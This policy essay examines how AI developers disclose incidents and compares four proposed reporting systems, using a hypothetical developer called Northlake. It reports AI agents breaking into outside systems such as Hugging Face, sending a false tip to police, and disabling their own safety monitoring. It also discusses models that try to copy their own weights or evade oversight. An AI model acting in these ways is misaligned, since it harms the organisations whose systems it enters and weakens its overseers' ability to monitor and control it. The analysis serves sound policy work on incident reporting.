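Companies disclosed more as pressure grew. OpenAI and Anthropic began by disclosing break-ins in July. By the autumn they were reporting much smaller matters, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. Before Anthropic's October report, OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unintended ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

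Anthropic's report is striking because outsiders were unlikely to discover these incidents. A spam filter had caught the false tip, and the visa forms were incomplete.

The task force's demand cannot explain Anthropic's openness, because the demand came later. Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police on 7 October that it planned to publish a report that Friday. The FTC's inquiry is a more plausible source of pressure. Once an agency can demand a company's records of safety incidents, the company is less likely to keep an incident secret. Hiding one also becomes legally riskier for managers, as the obstruction conviction of Uber's former security chief showed. If Anthropic had already received its subpoena by late September, its lawyers would have had good reason to recommend disclosure.

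Anthropic may have had other reasons to disclose the incidents. It says it wants to publish regular reports on how its models behave, and it may value a reputation for openness. The incidents were also easy to admit, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic could announce new restrictions on internet access at the same time. A long list of minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that the same company would report the theft of its model weights.

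OpenAI kept disclosing incidents after the task force's harsh reply. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two more, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). But OpenAI had probably prepared some of these reports before the task force spoke, and the FTC was investigating it too.

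### Why blame may still produce less

Disclosing incidents has brought companies official investigations and a lawsuit. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. Three of the Accord's six signatories had disclosed incidents by the time they signed it. The other three may have had none to report, or may not have looked as hard. An expert cited by Reuters suspects that leading developers have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

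Blame is most likely to discourage companies from looking for incidents in the first place. Anthropic found the false tip because it chose to examine hundreds of millions of old transcripts. Any incident found this way is already weeks or months old, so a company that searches its records can be accused of reporting late, and it can avoid the accusation by not searching.

Suppose it would cost Northlake $200,000 to search its old tests for incidents, and it expects to find ten minor ones. Reporting each one would cost $300,000 in legal work and bad publicity, so searching and reporting would cost $3.2 million. If Northlake doesn't search, each incident has a 2% chance of becoming public and costing $5 million, so the expected cost for all ten is $1 million. A safe harbour that cut the cost of each report to $50,000 would reduce the total cost of searching and reporting to $700,000, so Northlake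 would search.

Penalties for not reporting incidents would not change this choice much unless they also applied to companies that failed to look for them. Officials could require developers to monitor their tests, as OpenAI has asked California to do, and measure any delay in reporting from the date of discovery, but the October demand did neither.

By November the task force had moved towards protecting companies from liability, and its officials asked other agencies for the 12-month limit. One account says they did this to get AI companies to report serious incidents. If so, at least some of them thought fear of liability was discouraging companies from reporting, despite the statement that reporting was not optional. The proposal would offer less to a company deciding whether to search for minor incidents like the false tip.

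## Proposals for AI companies: what each would require and protect

Since 2024, researchers, members of Congress and technology companies have proposed four new systems through which AI developers could report incidents. The earliest is a voluntary hub at NIST that Croxton and colleagues designed for the Federation of American Scientists. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make reporting compulsory. A month later Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader bill that would create its own reporting duty.

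In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, published the newest proposal, a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the exchange as a way to learn from incidents without focusing on blame. Companies that joined would agree to report to it.

| | NIST hub | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE |
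|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody, but anyone may | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Members |
| Who receives the report | NIST | Commerce Department | A new AI security official at Commerce | The exchange |
| Deadline for the first report | None | 7 days | 72 hours | 4 business days |
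| Is theft of weights covered if nobody is hurt? | Yes | Yes, and so are credible attempts | Yes | Unclear |
| Are near misses covered? | Yes | Some | No separate category | Some |
| Protection | Confidentiality and optional anonymity | Confidentiality, legal privilege and limits on use | Restricted access to the report | Confidential first report |
| Help in return | Better access to the hub's data | None promised | None in the reporting section | Shared analysis and security advice |
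| Penalty for silence | None | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | No legal penalty |

None of the four proposals was in operation by early December 2026. The House sent Moran's bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which lists him as the only sponsor. Obernolte's bill had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. If either bill became law, Commerce would have 180 days to set up its system.

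Congress has not created the hub, but another House bill would set up something similar. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary NIST programme for reporting AI flaws and failures, with a national database. NIST has invited voluntary reports since October without a new law. SAFE was still a draft in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments.

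### Which incidents count

Under either bill, a developer could no longer keep the theft of its weights secret until someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. Moran's bill also covers failed thefts that the developer thinks had a credible chance of success, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of the company.

Neither bill clearly covers research secrets like those a hacker took from OpenAI in 2023. Moran's definition of weights extends to other internal material only if someone could use it to reproduce or run the model. A thief who read discussions among Northlake's engineers might learn how to train a better model, and Northlake would still have nothing to report.

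SAFE deals mainly with harm that AI agents do to others. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an agent that enters another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. These categories may not cover a human thief who copied Northlake's weights. But the draft would require a member to report an intrusion by a model, even if the model mistook the target for a simulation.

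The bills are less clear about such intrusions. The FRONTIER Act requires a report when a developer loses control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, but doesn't define loss of control. A developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could switch off. Moran's bill covers a model that tries to evade oversight or get into systems without permission, but exempts some behaviour that a test was designed to produce. OpenAI might have claimed this exemption in July because it was testing its models' hacking skills. The models were not told to attack Hugging Face, though, so the claim would probably have failed.

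The proposals differ most on near misses. Under Moran's bill, a near miss counts only if it involved a serious danger and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. If Northlake's model tried to break into a power company and failed only because the server was off for repairs, Northlake would have to report the near miss. If Northlake's own monitoring had stopped the attack, this part of the bill would not apply, though the attempt itself might still be reportable.

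This rule limits the number of reports but leaves out useful evidence about which safeguards work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part of SAFE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Nobody normally publishes an account of an agent that tested a boundary and failed to get through, though companies running similar agents could use one to check their own systems.

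### What officials and plaintiffs could do with a report

Moran's bill offers the strongest protection of the four. Nobody could use a company's report, or documents written only to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that company. No federal, state or local government could use the information in the report to regulate or penalise the company. The report would be exempt from public-records requests, and submitting it would not forfeit legal privilege or trade-secret protection. The same limits would apply if Commerce passed the report to law enforcement or an intelligence agency.

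The company would still be liable for the incident itself if someone could prove the case with information obtained "independently of the report". A strict reading of that phrase could stop investigators from using the report as a lead, as the aviation rules do. A court might read it more loosely and let the FTC demand the same facts from the company directly.

The protection also covers only cases against the developer, not cases against its managers. If Northlake reported that its security chief had ignored a warning, prosecutors might try to use the report against him personally. He may also decide how much detail the report includes, and after the conviction of Uber's security chief he would have reason to include little.

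Commerce and other agencies could still act on the report to prevent a danger to the public. Moran is also a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Buie-Moltz describes as giving federal officials emergency authority over certain powerful AI systems. Developers of those systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. If both bills became law, a report that no one could use to fine Northlake might still lead officials to shut down its most profitable model. Northlake's managers would consider that risk before reporting, but an exemption for reported dangers would be hard to defend.

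Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce staff could read a report only if they needed to know about it. State attorneys general could also choose to receive reports, and could then sue developers that broke the reporting rules. The bill's reporting section does not limit how the attorneys general may use the information. A company worried about a state investigation would therefore write a shorter report under this bill than under Moran's.

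SAFE would ask members to keep the most evidence while giving them the least legal protection. Members would preserve the agent's prompts, the tools it used, its permissions and its login credentials. Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia told Axios that the exchange was modelled on NASA's aviation system and compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. But NASA's system keeps only anonymous accounts, and flight recorders mainly help accident investigators, who work separately from NASA's system.

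The SAFE draft would expose members to legal risk, as the company TinyFish points out in its newsletter article *flight recorders without immunity*. The draft leaves regulators and affected parties with their existing legal rights, so a plaintiff could demand the records a member had kept for the exchange. Members would also publish preliminary findings within 30 days, where legal and security concerns allowed, so plaintiffs would know what to ask for.

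The alliance hopes companies will take part anyway because security specialists already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But he was describing reactions to a draft, before anyone had been required to hand over logs that might embarrass them. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, are not members of the alliance.

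### The daily penalties

The penalties in the two bills could be large enough to change a developer's decision. In the earlier example, reporting the theft of its weights would cost Northlake $10 million, while hiding it had an expected cost of $6 million (a 20% chance of losing $30 million). The table shows the expected cost of hiding the theft, in millions of dollars, assuming that any discovery would come 30 days after the report was due.

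| | Maximum penalty | Half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 0.2 × (30 + 60) = 18 | 0.2 × (30 + 30) = 12 |
| FRONTIER Act | 0.2 × (30 + 30) = 12 | 0.2 × (30 + 15) = 9 |

Reporting is cheaper in every case except the last. California's much smaller penalty had almost no effect on the same choice.

But daily penalties can also discourage a company that has already missed the deadline from reporting at all. If Northlake comes forward 30 days late under Moran's bill, it could owe up to $60 million. If it stays silent, it believes it has an 80% chance of paying nothing. The bill's limits on how reports can be used would not help, because they let Commerce use a report to punish lateness. Commerce would have to consider good faith and other mitigating factors when setting the penalty, but a lawyer could not tell Northlake in advance how much these would reduce it. A fixed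 penalty reduction for companies that come forward before anyone asks would give late reporters a better reason to do so.

### The case for help before blame

Timothy Laseter, the business professor who warned that punishment could drive AI companies to hide problems, thinks the main goal of policy should be to "maximize rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation". His argument depends on how quickly AI is changing. Buie-Moltz explains that tests can reveal dangers that neither developers nor regulators fully expected. Officials can't write a detailed rule against a failure they have never seen, so they rely on the company that sees it first.

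In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026), Satya Thallam, who also helped to write the hub proposal, blames the recent escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments. He says that cybersecurity standards already several years old could have prevented them, and thinks Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting in response. If he is right about the cause, reports are worth sharing quickly, because officials could tell other developers which connection to close before they understood everything about a model's behaviour.

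Suppose Northlake and four other developers use the same faulty test software. Northlake reports an escape on Monday, an agency warns the other four on Tuesday, and they can fix their tests that week. If the agency first spends six months deciding whether Northlake was careless, the other four may have escapes of their own.

Moran and his supporters also stress speed. In his announcement, reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper, he says the government needs information so that it can act quickly when something goes wrong. His bill would let companies send an incomplete report and add facts later. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says it would give the government a "reliable window" into dangerous models without telling companies how to innovate.

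But neither Moran's bill nor the FRONTIER Act's reporting section commits anyone to help the company. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes incident reporting as generally one-way, from the company to the authority, unlike information sharing, in which companies exchange whatever they find useful. Colonial Pipeline got help after it called the FBI, including from officials who dealt with other agencies on its behalf. A developer might want a similar contact who could reach the FBI, cloud providers and other developers outside business hours.

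The NIST hub would give companies something in return for reporting, though not in an emergency. Croxton and colleagues suggest that those who report could see the hub's data earlier or in more detail than others. A company could refuse to share its report with other contributors, but would then lose this access unless it let them see an anonymous version with sensitive details removed. This is sensible, because a company that wants warnings from its competitors would have to give them some too. The access would not help Northlake much if it were the only company reporting.

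There is no direct evidence yet that offering help would make AI developers report more incidents. But officials could try it without giving up punishment. One agency could help the company in the first few days, and a regulator could investigate later using the company's ordinary records.

### Objections and replies

Thallam's explanation of the escapes also supports an objection to protecting the companies involved. If security standards several years old would have prevented the incidents, the developers look careless. A lenient rule could protect them from the consequences and give them less reason to follow the standards next time.

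A narrow use limitation largely answers this objection. It would keep Northlake's report out of a case but let investigators use the messages in which its managers ignored a warning. Congress could also withdraw the protection from a company that lied, reported late or failed to fix the problem. Some careless companies would still escape a penalty because the government could not prove its case without using their reports. That is a real drawback, but if a company would otherwise have stayed silent, the government would probably have had no case.

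People harmed by an incident need compensation as well as warnings. Moran's bill leaves the hospital supplier free to sue Northlake after a break-in, but the supplier could not obtain Northlake's report. It would have to build its case from logs, and Northlake might hold nearly all of them. The standard set of technical facts that Schwarcz and colleagues propose would help. Northlake would have to give the supplier the times, the systems its model entered and what the model copied, but its analysis of its own mistakes would stay confidential.

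The supplier also needs to be told about the break-in. Neither Moran's bill nor the FRONTIER Act's reporting section requires a developer to tell the victim. Northlake could fulfil its duty by telling only Commerce, while the supplier kept running a server that Northlake's model had entered. SAFE handles this much better. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and would notify customers within 72 hours if they had credible reason to think those customers' data was exposed. Congress could add a similar duty to either bill without weakening the protection for the report.

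Secrecy also leaves the public with little information about which developers are careful. Moran's bill would require Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders about some reports, but not to publish anything. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report, starting by January 2028, that combined incidents and removed companies' names. The report could show whether thefts were becoming more common, but not which company had repeatedly lost its weights. SAFE members would publish their own findings within 30 days where "appropriate", which leaves them considerable freedom.

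Confidentiality is easiest to justify while other companies still have the same weakness. After they have fixed it, the reasons for secrecy are mainly commercial. A law could therefore keep the report confidential for a fixed period and then require a short public account. A developer that expected this might write a more guarded report, so the public account would need to omit the most damaging details, such as which engineer made the mistake.

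Large companies could also gain too much influence over the exchange that receives the reports. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting of SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Some of them sell security products, so they could benefit if the exchange recommended controls that only their products provided. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation says the exchange should be independent enough that no vendor or part of the industry controls its findings, but the companies still have to turn that principle into voting rules.

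SAFE is currently less likely to become a tool of the leading developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the alliance published the draft. But it would learn little about their models unless they did. A public agency avoids some of these problems, although developers could influence it too. Under Moran's bill, Commerce would have to consult them when deciding which models to cover. This makes sense because they know the technology, but it also lets them argue for a high threshold.

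Finally, a safe harbour may be worth little to companies that face few penalties. If no law requires Northlake to report a theft, a promise to waive the penalty for the theft gives it no new reason to report it.

This objection is strongest when weights are stolen, because the main costs of reporting are then commercial. It is weaker when a model breaks into a system, because fraud, hacking and consumer protection laws already apply and private lawsuits are already possible. Even without a new duty to report, a company whose weights were stolen might want help finding the thief. The best reply is probably to combine a clear duty to report with strong protection for companies that comply, as Moran's bill partly does.

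### Stolen weights, found on a Friday

Suppose an alarm goes off at Northlake at 6 pm on a Friday. The table follows the company under each bill separately, assuming the bill is law, Commerce has written the rules and Northlake's newest model is covered.

| Time | What Northlake learns | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 pm | A server has sent a very large file to an unknown address | No duty yet, since it may be a backup | No duty yet |
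| Friday, 11 pm | The file contained the model's weights, and the sender used a stolen password | The 72 hours begin | The seven days begin |
| Saturday, 3 pm | The thief demands $2 million and threatens to give the model to a gang that attacks hospitals | Northlake may have to tell law enforcement by 11 pm | A faster deadline applies if there is an imminent risk of serious harm |
| Monday, 11 pm | Investigators still don't know how the thief got the password | The report to Commerce is due | No new deadline |
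| The next Friday | Managers had ignored a warning about the account | Northlake may amend its report | The report to Commerce is due |

Northlake first has a reason to delay on Friday evening, because under both bills the 72-hour deadline starts when it reasonably believes the theft has happened. If it sends its engineers home and compares the files on Monday, it could argue that the 72 hours began on Monday. That would give the thief a weekend to move the weights. A rule that started the deadline when a careful company would have known about the theft could discourage this delay.

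The most useful call would be to the FBI or the company that owns the receiving server, preferably before midnight, because they might be able to freeze the server before the thief moved the file elsewhere. Neither bill requires that call on Friday night, because no one's life is in imminent danger yet. Northlake might also worry that Moran's protections apply only to its report to Commerce, so what it told the FBI would be less well protected.

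Saturday's threat may trigger the FRONTIER Act's 24-hour deadline for telling law enforcement about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A cautious lawyer would count from Friday at 11 pm, when Northlake discovered the theft, leaving eight hours to report. Another might count from the threat, or say that a criminal's boast does not create an imminent risk. Northlake could spend most of the weekend on this argument. Under Moran's bill, Commerce's rules would set the faster deadline, and Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform the ten congressional leaders. Northlake would worry more about a leak as more people learned of the theft.

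Paying the $2 million would not remove the duty to report under either bill. It would only make the report more awkward to write.

The FRONTIER Act would require Northlake to report, by Monday night, the date of the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Commerce could ask for more in its rules. Northlake's lawyers would probably send little beyond the minimum, because a state attorney general might read the report. The government would know that someone had copied the weights but might not learn how.

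The report under Moran's bill would come four days later but should be much more useful. Northlake would have to include any known weakness or failed safeguard, which could mean admitting that managers had ignored a warning. Nobody could use that admission against the company in court, but a plaintiff could still demand the original warning. The managers would have less protection than the company, so they might press for vaguer wording.

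Either bill would therefore clearly require Northlake to report, and the company would have a strong financial reason to comply if it expected a large penalty. But it would still have reasons to wait until the last permitted hour, and neither bill would reward it for calling on Friday night instead. A better system could fully protect a company that phoned immediately, even if it knew almost nothing, and treat the written report as a follow-up.

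### Protection when the developer's model broke in

Some of these protections would work just as well if Northlake's model had broken into the hospital supplier. Preserving legal privilege and shielding the company from lawsuits over the act of reporting would make it easier for Northlake to share its findings, without excusing the break-in.

A use limitation could also apply to both kinds of incident, but Northlake should have to do more to qualify after its model attacks someone else. It should have to tell the supplier immediately, preserve the model's records and provide the technical facts the supplier needs to repair its systems. Otherwise Northlake could satisfy its legal duty with a confidential report to Commerce while leaving the supplier in danger.

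Limiting the details of an incident to the reporting company and the government makes sense only when the company is the victim. After a theft from Northlake, it and the government may reasonably keep the details to themselves while they look for the thief. But if Northlake's model breaks into the supplier's systems, the supplier has the stronger claim to the information.

Waiving penalties, as the aviation system does, is appropriate for a near miss. If the model has done damage, reducing the penalty in return for prompt reporting would be better than waiving it entirely, and the developer should still have to compensate the supplier. A company that knowingly left its tests connected to the internet should get less leniency than one that made an honest mistake.

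The 12-month limit on liability that White House officials suggested in November is suitable only for a company that is the victim of an incident. If a foreign intelligence service stole Northlake's weights despite reasonable security, there would be a good case for sparing Northlake a fine. If Northlake's model broke into the hospital supplier's systems during a test, only the supplier could make that case, because Northlake chose to run the test and was in the best position to make it safe.

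Practical help would also go to different companies. After a theft, investigators would help Northlake trace the file and warn others that criminals might have a dangerous model. If Northlake's model broke into the supplier's systems, the supplier would need most of the help. Northlake would provide some of it by explaining what the model had done and paying for repairs.
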